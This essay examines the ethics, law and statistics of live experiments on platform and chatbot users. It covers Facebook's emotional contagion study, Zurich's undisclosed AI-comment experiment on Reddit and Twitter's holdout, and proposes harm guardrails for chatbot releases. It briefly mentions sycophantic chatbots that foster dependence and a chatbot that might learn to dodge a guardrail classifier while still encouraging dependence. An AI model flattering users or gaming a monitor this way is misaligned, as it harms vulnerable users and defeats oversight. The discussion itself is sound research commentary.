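The permission that users give a company looks very different from informed consent. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports on a study of 28 lengthy privacy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The study found that all six companies used customers' chats to train their models by default, and only some let users opt out. Users have to accept such policies to use the product, though most would struggle to understand them.

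Under the Common Rule, a consent form has to begin with the facts most likely to help someone decide, and it cannot ask people to give up any legal rights. Terms of service usually cover every future change to the product in a single agreement, and they often limit the company's liability. Users who do not know about an A/B test can avoid it only if they stop using the chatbot.

In the US, the main federal limit on such tests is the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Jennifer King, who led the privacy study, asked Congress for further protections in November 2025. According to her summary of the testimony (King, 2025), she recommended that companies stop automatically enrolling users in model training, and that they track and report users' experiences of harm. Both steps would give users or the public more information, but neither would require companies to get consent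 for A/B tests.

A bill called the DETOUR Act would forbid online services with more than 100 million monthly users to divide users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent. The companies would also need independent review boards, and would have to tell users at least every 90 days about experiments meant to increase engagement. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the bill in 2019, and supporters reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023. None of these versions became law.

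The bill defines an experiment broadly enough to include a test of a chatbot's tone, and perhaps tests of many harmless changes. A company that had to ask for consent would also learn only how a warmer tone affects people who agree to experiments, and might have to release the change to everyone else untested.

### What European law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Consent is one basis. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", as long as people's rights and interests do not outweigh them. A company can often rely on legitimate interests to run an A/B test without asking for consent, but it must tell people how it uses their data and let them object.

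The regulation protects health information more strictly than other personal data, so a test of engagement can face fewer legal obstacles than a test that checks for harm. Counting how many messages people send is relatively easy to justify, but software that labels users as possibly suicidal creates health data, for which a company generally needs explicit consent or a specific exception. When Facebook introduced software in 2017 to scan posts for signs of suicidal intent, it left out the EU, reportedly because of these restrictions. The regulation does allow some leeway for scientific research, with safeguards, and separate EU rules give some researchers access to platform data.

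The EU AI Act limits what a company may do to people in a test, even if they have consented. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Testing whether a chatbot can keep lonely users online by pleading with them might break these rules, depending on the harm it caused. But as Tappin's criticism of the Act implies, a regulator would first have to decide what to compare the chatbot with.

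The Act has consent rules for tests in "real-world conditions", meaning outside a laboratory. The organiser must tell participants the test's aims, conditions and duration, allow them to withdraw, and get approval from a national authority. These rules have applied since August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, such as AI used to select job applicants or influence votes. A general chatbot does not count as high-risk just because people might become attached to it, so the rules would usually not cover an ordinary test of tone.

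### Facebook's emotional contagion study

To test whether emotions spread between people online, Facebook changed how often emotional posts appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 people for one week in January 2012. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two university researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in June 2014 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

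Software classed a friend's post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. In one arm, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out when that user opened the feed. In a second arm, negative posts were left out in the same way. Each arm had its own comparison group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts regardless of emotion. The researchers then counted the emotional words in people's own posts.

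People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. The rule of thumb for sample size calls for 40,000 people per arm to detect an effect that small, and the study had around 155,000, so the results are probably not a fluke. But they are weak evidence about anyone's mood, because the software would have counted "not happy" as positive, and people may copy their friends' tone without feeling any different.

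Public anger focused on consent. The paper claimed that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent for the research. Forbes soon reported that the policy did not mention research at the time of the experiment, and that Facebook added the word four months later. Even the later wording would have fallen well short of the Common Rule's standard, since it did not describe the study or explain how to refuse.

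Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that the project did not need to go through its review board because Facebook had run the experiment and Hancock had seen only results, not data that could identify anyone. But the paper credited all three authors with designing the research. By that reasoning, academics who help plan an experiment can avoid review by letting a company run it.

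In July the journal published an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers that stops short of a retraction. The editors accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, and said they had considered the paper appropriate to publish. But they were concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

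Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused. He said the team had wanted to check the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. He said it had also feared that negative posts might drive people away from Facebook. The experiment therefore addressed both wellbeing and engagement. Later that year, Facebook announced extra training and an internal review panel for sensitive research.

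Those reforms were useful, but the episode also gave companies a reason to keep results to themselves. Facebook had been adjusting its feed for years without an outcry on this scale until it published a paper. LinkedIn faced similar criticism in 2022 after experiments on millions of its members were published.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Unlike Facebook, which experimented on its own service, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an undisclosed experiment on someone else's forum, Reddit's r/changemyview, between November 2024 and March 2025. Members of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

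Some comments responded only to the post. For others, a second AI model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from earlier posts, and the reply was tailored to that profile. A third kind came from a model the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas. Several of the supposed commenters had invented identities, including a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the AI model also included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

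A draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. That comparison is less reliable because, although the researchers randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI comment, the human comments came from whoever replied, including people who weren't trying hard to persuade. A fairer test would have compared the AI with people who were trying equally hard.

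The researchers told the moderators about the study only after collecting the data, and the moderators informed the forum's members in April 2025. The moderators objected to the deception and said that the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the university's ethics commission. The researchers replied that the test would not have been realistic if people had known about the AI, that a member of the team had checked every comment before posting it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive AI could be before malicious users exploited it.

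The experiment went ahead after an ethics review. The commission had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as fully as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal action. The researchers decided not to publish.

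Even someone who accepts some undisclosed experiments can object to this design, because the researchers could have studied persuasion without inventing a rape survivor. OpenAI had already tested its models on old posts from the same forum by having evaluators compare AI arguments with human ones, so no member unknowingly argued with a machine. That method does not measure how a real poster would react, but Hackenburg and colleagues have measured opinion changes in tens of thousands of people who agreed to take part.

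In the US, the exemption for benign interventions would not have covered the experiment, because forum members had not agreed in advance to any deception. A review board could have waived consent only if it found that fake personal histories and profiling would not harm members' rights or welfare.

### Do people object to experiments?

The reactions to Facebook and Zurich might suggest that the public dislikes experiments as such. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence for this from 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety steps. Each participant read that the director would do one of three things: print the steps on doctors' badges, hang them on posters, or randomly assign patients to rooms with one or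 the other and see which worked better. People often considered the experiment inappropriate even though either policy alone seemed fine.

In *Critical Condition*, published the same year, Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn concluded instead that people dislike bad policies, not experiments. In six studies, participants judged either a change that a company might make or an experiment that tested the change. If people accepted all the changes in an experiment, they also accepted the experiment, even when it involved deception or lacked consent. If they found one of the changes unacceptable, they judged the experiment less harshly than the change.

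The two teams used different settings and standards of comparison. Many of Meyer's scenarios involved medicine or public policy, and both options were meant to be unobjectionable. Mislavsky's team used scenarios about companies, included some changes that people disliked, and compared each experiment with its least acceptable option.

Mislavsky and colleagues also showed how averages can make people look averse to experiments when they are not. Suppose two people rate the hospital's policies from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and each considers an experiment only as acceptable as the policy they like less:

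| | Badges | Posters | Experiment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First person | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The experiment's average is a full point below that of either policy, although neither person rates it below both. In general:

average of min(A, B) ≤ min(average of A, average of B)

A and B are one person's ratings of the two policies, and min is the lower rating. When different participants rate the policies and the experiment, as in Meyer's main studies, researchers cannot tell this effect from a real aversion.

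Researchers can tell whether people object to an experiment itself by having the same people rate the experiment and both policies in it. Meyer's team did this in follow-up work published in 2020 and found that some people objected to an experiment while approving of both policies. The averaging effect therefore does not explain all the objections. The most reasonable conclusion is that some people dislike experiments in themselves, at least in settings such as medicine, but that many object mainly to what an experiment does. A chatbot company cannot assume that users will accept a test just because they would accept either version of the chatbot.

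### What chatbot users say they accept

Two more recent studies asked about chatbots directly, though they focused mainly on data rather than live A/B tests. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues had 300 US ChatGPT users each read 30 short scenarios in which someone received their conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, and whether the user had consented. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the use was and how much it would concern them.

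Safeguards made a difference, while the recipient and the purpose made none that the study could detect:

| Change to the scenario | Effect on appropriateness (points out of 100) |
|---|---:|
| Not told about the data collection, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 |
| Told about it, instead of asked for consent | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Personal details left in, instead of removed | −2.0 |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 |
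| Given to a big technology company instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Used to study AI's risks to society instead of to improve users' experience | +0.4 (not significant) |

The paper presents consent as one of the things that matter, but people rated being told about the collection almost as highly as being asked for permission, which suggests that notice is what mainly matters. The effects are also small. The model's estimate for a hospital scenario with every safeguard is about 41 out of 100, still below the midpoint, compared with about 34 without the safeguards.

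Tran and colleagues found no sign that users trust safety researchers more than advertisers. University researchers and charities didn't gain significantly more trust either. This may be because people reading 30 similar scenarios looked for the one or two details that were easiest to judge. Participants also behaved less cautiously than their answers suggested. Although 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, 47% had used ChatGPT for health or wellness advice.

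In a smaller study, *Understanding People’s Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg asked 157 people in the US whether they would themselves join research that involved talking to a chatbot. Each person judged 12 study descriptions, and people were willing to join in 61% of cases. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

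Anonymity had by far the largest effect. People were least willing when the researchers would keep their name and email address with the conversation, and most willing when nobody could trace it to them. They were also less willing if the researchers would keep the data indefinitely instead of for two months, or reuse it without asking for consent again.

Here too, informing people seemed to matter more than asking their permission. On average, willingness rose by a similar amount whether researchers promised to inform participants about later uses, let them opt out, or asked them to opt in. There were some exceptions. For example, people whose names stayed attached to their conversations were more comfortable with being able to opt out than with having no further say.

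People's willingness to consent did not differ overall between a chatbot run by OpenAI and one run by the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. However, Alzughbi and colleagues found that people were warier of OpenAI when the study concerned medical advice and would not use their data to train the model. Using data to personalise the chatbot's replies increased willingness, perhaps because people expected to benefit.

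The abstract also says that wider access to the data made people less willing to take part, but the results show no significant overall effect. Wider access reduced willingness when people could be identified and increased it when they were fully anonymous. Researchers who want to share conversations therefore gain more from good anonymisation than from promising to keep the data within one team.

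Both studies recruited people who take online surveys, and other people may have stricter views. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and agreeing to share a conversation is different from agreeing to use a chatbot that might make the user lonelier. Researchers could learn more by inviting real users to take part, recording how many accept, and asking participants afterwards how they feel about it.

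### Does the double standard protect people?

One reason to hold universities to stricter rules is that researchers have sometimes sacrificed participants' interests to knowledge. Participants may gain nothing from a study, whereas a company usually needs its customers to stay satisfied. Researchers may also deliberately expose people to something they expect to be harmful, such as a sycophantic chatbot. A review board includes at least one member from outside the institution, and nobody with a conflicting interest in a study may vote on it. These rules guard against a team's enthusiasm for its own idea. In Zurich the commission gave sensible warnings, and it might have prevented much of the harm if it had had binding powers.

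But commercial incentives protect users only from harms that make them leave, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people may keep using a product that makes them worse off. A teenager whose chatbot becomes more manipulative is no safer just because the company never meant to publish its findings.

Michelle Meyer has argued since the Facebook dispute that people judge experiments too harshly because they forget the alternative, which is to make the change without testing it. If Facebook had simply changed everyone's feed without a comparison group, more people would have been exposed and nobody would have learned its effect. Suppose a warmer tone pushes one user in ten thousand into a crisis. Releasing it to all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would harm 120,000 people, while trying it first on one per cent would harm 1,200, and the company could then withdraw it. On these numbers,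 a rule that discouraged the test but allowed the release would be dangerous.

This argument assumes that the company looks for the crises and acts on them. A test that records only retention could harm 1,200 people and then lead the company to release the harmful version to everyone else. The argument also does not justify testing a version that nobody would otherwise release, such as a deliberately cruel chatbot built to see what happens. It is strongest when the company is seriously considering both versions and measures harm as one of the outcomes.

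Extending the Common Rule to companies would not by itself guarantee that review boards consider how companies use their test results. The rule tells boards to weigh the risks to a study's participants, but not the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. A board could approve a low-risk, seven-day test of engagement without considering what a company might do with the results of a hundred such tests. Boards would also have to handle a huge number of tests, most of them about matters like button colours.

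A narrower rule could require review only for tests that deliberately change how a chatbot treats people emotionally, target vulnerable users or involve children. Companies could tell users in plain language that such tests take place, let them opt out, and explain the results afterwards. The survey evidence suggests that telling users about the tests would give them much of what they say they want, though it would not make a harmful test acceptable. Users who opted out would be missing from the results, but probably far fewer people would opt out than would decline to volunteer for a study. The rule could apply whether or not a company planned to publish, so that keeping its findings secret would no longer give it an advantage.

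## Product experiments reused to answer questions about harm

A company can sometimes use the results of a past product test to answer a question the test wasn't designed for, as Twitter and LinkedIn have both done. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, but an AI company could reuse its own tests in the same way, or design new ones to measure harm as well as engagement.

### Twitter's holdout

Twitter originally showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In 2016 it introduced a ranked feed, which uses machine learning to predict which posts a person will like, share or reply to, and tends to put those first. Twitter left a random 1% of accounts on the old feed as a holdout, a group kept on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. It compared the holdout with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed, and used the differences to improve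 the ranking.

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used the same two groups to find out whether ranking gave some politicians a larger audience than others. (Belli is the former Twitter researcher who now calls for stronger guardrails on chatbots.) Their measure was:

amplification = (share of the ranked-feed group who saw a party's posts / share of the holdout who saw them) − 1

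If a party's posts reached 2% of the holdout and 3% of the ranked-feed group, the amplification would be 50%.

The team examined posts made between April and August 2020 by 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries. By then the holdout included nearly two million daily active accounts. In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, it amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Ranking did not generally favour far-left or far-right parties over moderate ones, although many people had feared that it did.

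These results show who saw the posts, but not why the ranking favoured them or whether anyone's opinions changed. People in the holdout saw posts that friends with the ranked feed had shared, which made the two groups more alike, so the true effects were probably larger. A chatbot experiment would have less of this problem, since people mostly talk to chatbots alone.

Twitter automatically assigned accounts to the experiment, including new accounts at sign-up, and kept each one in the same group for as long as it existed. Critics of platform experiments object that users give no meaningful consent and that nobody independent oversees the tests, and both objections apply here. However, the later analysis used existing records for another purpose without changing anyone's feed, so abandoning it would only have prevented that reuse.

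VentureBeat reported that Twitter dismissed its entire machine-learning ethics team within days of Elon Musk buying the company in October 2022. Joan Deitchman, a manager on the team, listed algorithmic amplification among its research subjects in a post quoted by ForkLog. Twitter was never required to do this research. A year before the dismissals, Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* said that any executive could easily make a case against it.

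Outsiders have since studied the platform, now called X, without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited US users through a survey firm and obtained their consent. They randomly assigned each person to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people completed the final survey, which asked about political opinions, something Twitter's holdout could not measure.

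People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this difference arose partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after people turned it off. If so, a company that wants to measure a new feature's effects should set aside a holdout group before release, because removing the feature later may not undo them.

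### LinkedIn's tests

LinkedIn's "People You May Know" feature suggests new contacts. In 2015 and 2019, the company ran tests to make these suggestions more relevant, randomly varying them for more than 20 million members. Some versions suggested more people who shared many contacts with the member, and others suggested more distant acquaintances.

In *A causal test of the strength of weak ties*, Rajkumar, Saint-Jacques and colleagues (2022) used the tests to examine a 1973 theory by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. He argued that acquaintances, or "weak ties", are especially useful to job seekers because they hear about jobs that close friends don't.

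When the researchers compared connections across LinkedIn's enormous set of ordinary records, stronger ties appeared to lead to more jobs. But this comparison could mislead, because ability, effort and sociability affect both whom people know and what jobs they get. The researchers therefore used only the differences in people's connections that resulted from the random assignment. This reversed the result, with moderately weak ties leading to the most jobs and a peak at around ten shared contacts, according to MIT News' *The power of weak ties in gaining new employment*.

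Even the randomised tests were not large enough for every question. The 2015 wave had over four million subjects, but when the team added up each person's job moves, it could not reliably distinguish the effects of weak, medium and strong ties. It had to analyse the 19 million new connections individually. The 2019 wave was larger but too recent to show who had changed jobs, so the team counted job applications instead.

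The publication drew criticism over consent. Natasha Singer reported in the New York Times (reprinted in the NZ Herald) that LinkedIn's privacy policy mentioned research but did not explicitly tell members that it might experiment on them. LinkedIn barred outside researchers from running such experiments. Michael Zimmer, who directs a centre on data ethics at Marquette University, pointed out that the experiments apparently gave some members better access to jobs than others.

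LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and had answered the research questions "without any experimentation on members". That is hard to reconcile with randomised tests on 20 million members. Sinan Aral of MIT, a co-author of the study, gave a better defence, saying the purpose was to learn which algorithm helped people find work and then give it to everyone. But LinkedIn told the newspaper that it had not changed "People You May Know" because of the study, though it had used the findings in other features, such as an alert when a contact is hiring.

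Accounts differ on whether this was purely a reuse of product tests. Singer reports that the researchers thought of the study after the first wave. MIT News writes that the group had the idea while Saint-Jacques was a doctoral student, and could engineer the experiment once he joined LinkedIn. If the academic question influenced the design of the tests, members were research subjects from the start. MIT's review board approved the study, but LinkedIn's members had no chance to refuse.

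### AI companies' live tests of harm

The closest example from an AI company concerns GPT-5. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a page on a site that collects AI test results, lists preliminary figures for gpt-5-main, OpenAI's label for the fast model in GPT-5. Sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users, presumably compared with GPT-4o. Only OpenAI could have run this test. The page gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so the figures are best treated as provisional.

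After withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals for sycophancy. If the figures are right, it had since corrected that weakness. A company can evidently use a live test to measure a harmful tendency as well as how often people return. But this test measured what the chatbot wrote, and a user may receive less flattery without becoming less lonely or dependent.

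A brief search found no AI company that had published a live test measuring users' wellbeing or dependence, either as an outcome or as a guardrail metric. Companies may have run such tests privately. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduces the October 2025 update for users in distress, mentions advice from more than 170 mental health experts but no randomised test.

Experimental evidence on these outcomes is also scarce outside the companies, according to *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes new measures of how AI affects people's lives. It singles out a study by Ibrahim and colleagues that assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks and examined the effects on their relationships. An AI company could study the same question as part of an ordinary release.

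### Adding a harm check to a release

Suppose OpenAI wants to release the warmer tone imagined earlier. It could keep a random 1% of weekly users, or 12 million people, on the old tone and choose another random 1% from those who get the new one. It would compare the two groups for several months, using its logs to detect rare harms and a survey to measure changes in how people feel.

The logs would show how many people in each arm had signs of suicidal planning, delusions or heightened attachment. OpenAI put the share of users with heightened attachment at 0.15%. If the software made no mistakes in flagging these users, 12 million people per arm would be enough to detect a relative change of about 3% in that share.

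Software makes mistakes, and there could be more of them in one arm than the other. Suppose it wrongly flags one message in 10,000, and people in the warm arm write 22 messages a week instead of 20. About 0.22% of people in the warm arm would have a false flag in a given week, compared with 0.20% in the old arm. This would look like a 10% rise in harm, although people had only written more messages. The company could avoid this by checking the same number of messages from each person. It should also check only what users write, since a warmer chatbot's own words might trigger a classifier that looks for attachment.

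The company would invite 100,000 randomly chosen people from each arm to take the survey. If 5% agreed, it would have 5,000 answers per arm, enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations (4/√5,000). On a loneliness scale with a standard deviation of 10 points, that is 0.6 points. The smallest detectable difference in the month-long ChatGPT trial was about 2.2 points.

The questionnaire could be short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the companion app Character.AI, measured wellbeing with six questions, one each on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. Answers to the six were closely related, which suggests their average is a reasonably consistent score. An earlier survey of Character.AI users, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), paid participants $4 each. At that rate, surveying 10,000 people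 would cost $40,000, less than half of what the ChatGPT trial paid its 981 participants.

The invitation should explain the research and ask for consent, including permission to link a person's answers to their arm and their chatbot use. Linking answers to the conversations themselves would probably reduce participation. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, only 237 of 1,131 people shared their chat histories. If the same proportion of the 5,000 agreed, each arm would have about 1,050 people with linked conversations, enough to detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations. More people might agree when the company already has the conversations, because they would not have to send anything.

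The survey could not replace the logs because only seven or eight of the 5,000 people in each arm would be expected to show heightened attachment. The survey was still needed because the logs would miss anyone who became lonelier without telling the chatbot.

### Deciding what would stop the release

Before the test begins, the company should decide how much harm it would accept. If the guardrail is to release the update unless harm has risen by a statistically significant amount, it is easiest to pass with a small survey. With 300 answers per arm, users in the warm arm could be 0.15 standard deviations lonelier and the difference would still not be significant.

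A better rule requires the company to show that any harm is small:

release only if measured rise + 1.96 × standard error < largest acceptable rise

The standard error of the difference between two arms with n answers each is √(2/n) standard deviations. With 5,000 answers per arm, it is 0.02. If the largest acceptable rise in loneliness is 0.05 standard deviations, the measured rise must be below about 0.01 for the update to pass. With 300 answers per arm, the standard error is 0.08, so the update would fail even if the survey found no rise, which would give the company a reason to collect more data.

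The same rule can apply to signs of crisis in the logs. Choosing the largest acceptable rise in these signs is a moral decision as well as a statistical one, because a very small average effect across a billion people could include serious harm to some of them. The company could publish its limits before the test so that they are harder to relax after a promising rise in retention.

### How unequal response could spoil the survey

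The design depends on similar people responding in each arm. Suppose the warmer tone has no effect on loneliness, but makes the lonelier half of users fonder of the company and so more willing to answer its survey. In the old arm, 5% of each half respond. In the warm arm, 6% of the lonelier half and 5% of the less lonely half respond.

| | Old arm | Warm arm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers from the lonelier half (50,000 invited) | 2,500 | 3,000 |
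| Answers from the less lonely half (50,000 invited) | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Average loneliness, compared with all users (standard deviations) | 0 | +0.07 |

If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, each half differs from the overall average by about 0.8 standard deviations. The warm arm's average is therefore (3,000 × 0.8 − 2,500 × 0.8) / 5,500, or about 0.07 standard deviations. With samples this large, a difference of that size would arise by chance only about twice in 10,000 tests, so the company would wrongly conclude that warmth makes people lonely. If the lonelier half had been less willing to respond in the warm arm, the same error could have hidden a real harm.

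Analysts could estimate how much the extra 500 answers might bias the result by calculating the difference between the arms twice, first without the 500 loneliest people in the warm arm and then without the 500 least lonely. In this example the two results are −0.10 and +0.26 standard deviations. The survey would be compatible with a moderate benefit, a larger harm or no effect, even though the response rates differed by only half a percentage point. This method assumes that the warmer tone never made anyone less willing to respond.

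Even with equal response rates, the arms might not be comparable, because different kinds of people could respond in each. A similar problem arises when people leave a study. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, 22.7% of those who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who did not. The researchers checked whether dropout explained their results and concluded that it did not.

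The company can reduce the problem by inviting a sample of everyone originally assigned to the test, including people who have stopped using the chatbot. It should send the invitations by email, since a pop-up in the app would reach more people in whichever arm used the chatbot more. It also has records from before the test for everyone it invites, so it can check whether respondents had similar habits across arms. It could then offer a larger payment to a few thousand randomly chosen people who ignored the invitation and see whether their answers change the result.

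### Keeping people on a version that may harm them

If a company believes that its old chatbot is harmful, it should not keep anyone on it just to finish a study. An update that clearly improves replies to suicidal users should go to everyone as soon as possible. If technical limits spread the release over several days, the company could still learn from it by updating accounts in random order and comparing those that got the new version on Monday with those still waiting on Thursday.

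Often the company will not know which version is worse. A warmer tone might comfort some people and make others dependent, so the company would not knowingly be giving either group the more harmful chatbot. Taking away a familiar version can also hurt people. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the strong bonds users had formed with earlier models, and argues that companies should normally give people at least several months to move to a new one.

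The company can also limit how many people a holdout puts at risk. With reliable software, a holdout of little more than a million people, rather than 12 million, would be enough to detect a 10% rise in signs of suicidal planning. Someone outside the product team should see the results as they arrive and be able to end the test. The holdout also needs an end date. Twitter's had been running for four years when Huszár and colleagues collected their data, and four years would be far too long to leave people on a chatbot that might be encouraging delusions.

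### Effects that take months

Seven-day tests like Meta's would miss harms that develop slowly. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed people twice and found that those who kept using AI companions tended to have lower wellbeing later, partly because they spent less time with other people. However, some of them may have turned to a chatbot because they were already lonely.

A holdout can last much longer than an ordinary A/B test, so the company could repeat its survey after one, three and six months. One difficulty with longer tests is that people in the holdout may use the new version through a second account or at work. If a quarter of them did so and reacted to it like everyone else, the measured difference would shrink by a quarter. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so the company would need about 1.8 times as many people (1/0.75²) to detect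 it.

The chatbot will also change for other reasons during those months. If the company gives every later update only to the warm arm, it will be comparing two chatbots that differ in dozens of ways. Twitter had this problem because it kept changing the ranked feed while the holdout's feed stayed much the same. A chatbot company could avoid it by giving both arms any update unrelated to tone. This would take extra engineering work, and some updates would be impossible to separate from tone.

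### Teaching a company to influence people

The results of a harm test could help a company do more harm. If a company learned that lonely people found a chatbot more attractive when it shared made-up secrets, the company could stop the chatbot from doing so or make it do so deliberately. Twitter's holdout data likewise had two uses, as the company improved its ranking with the same data that later revealed political differences. A model that predicted users' attachment could also help a company choose a chatbot's training examples, as models of users' reactions did in *CharacterFlywheel*.

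But companies can already find out what keeps people talking without measuring harm. A company that tests only engagement might adopt the made-up confidences without knowing that they made people dependent. If it measured dependence, managers would at least see the harm, and a guardrail could stop the release.

This reply is less convincing when the results identify which people are easiest to influence. A list of users who become attached after a bereavement would be much more useful to a manipulator than the average effect of warmth on loneliness. The company could give product teams only the totals for each arm, and keep individual scores away from advertising, personalisation and training. It should also avoid training the chatbot directly on the measure it uses as a guardrail, because the chatbot might learn to avoid the words the classifier detects while still encouraging dependence.

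Tests of deliberately manipulative tactics carry the greatest risk because they mainly show a company which tactics work. Consented studies can examine those tactics on far fewer people. A test that only checks an update the company already plans to release for signs of crisis gives the company much less information it could misuse. In either case, the company could later weaken its own restrictions on the data, just as Twitter got rid of its ethics team, and users could not know unless someone outside the company could check.

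## Giving outside researchers access to company data

To check what a company knows about its users, outsiders need records that the company controls. Social media companies once shared some of these records voluntarily, but have largely stopped. Twitter ended free research access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Chatbots are even harder to study from outside because conversations with them are normally private.

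Researchers have several possible ways in, which differ in the data they provide and in who has the final say:

| Route | Data | Who chooses the questions | Who can stop or delay the work | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership with a company | Logs, surveys and live experiments | Researchers and the company | The company | Studies of the 2020 US election and a few of chatbots |
| Legal access in the EU | Internal records, including A/B test results | Researchers, if they study a "systemic risk" | The regulator, and a company that objects | No approved request by mid-September 2026 |
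| Orders from a regulator | Documents and statistics | The regulator | The regulator, which may keep answers confidential | Few published findings on chatbots |
| Query system | Totals and averages | Whoever may send queries | The organisations that hold the records | Many studies of drug safety |
| Donated data and browser tools | Volunteers' records and reactions | Researchers | A company that blocks the tools | Collections of chats and experiments on social media |

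### Meta's 2020 election studies

The largest partnership so far examined how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 US election. Academics and Meta's researchers ran experiments on tens of thousands of users who had agreed to take part, and linked their survey answers to records of their activity on the platforms. *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023.

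In one experiment, Meta switched randomly chosen participants from its ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these participants spent less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, reports that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation or turnout.

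The project also produced evidence on wellbeing. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) compares people who gave up one of the platforms for the six weeks before the election with people who gave it up for only the first week. A combined score for happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who gave up Facebook for the full six weeks and 0.04 for those who gave up Instagram. Outside researchers had helped publish an experiment much like the one Meta abandoned in Project Mercury. The effects are small, and participants again knew what they had given up.

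Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison was the independent observer of Meta's 2020 US election research partnership. He sat in on 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He told Hendrix (2023, *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*) that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

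Meta paid for the research, although the academics took no money for themselves. They had the final say on the design of each study and the interpretation of its results, while Meta could refuse anything it thought would endanger users' privacy or break its legal obligations. The company also ruled out testing new features. The academics could compare the existing ranked feed with a chronological one, for example, but could not design a third feed that might reduce hostility.

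The academics never had the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen, so they depended on knowing what to ask for. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data, since another paper in the project was doing so. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or whether Meta's staff had withheld something. Former employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything.

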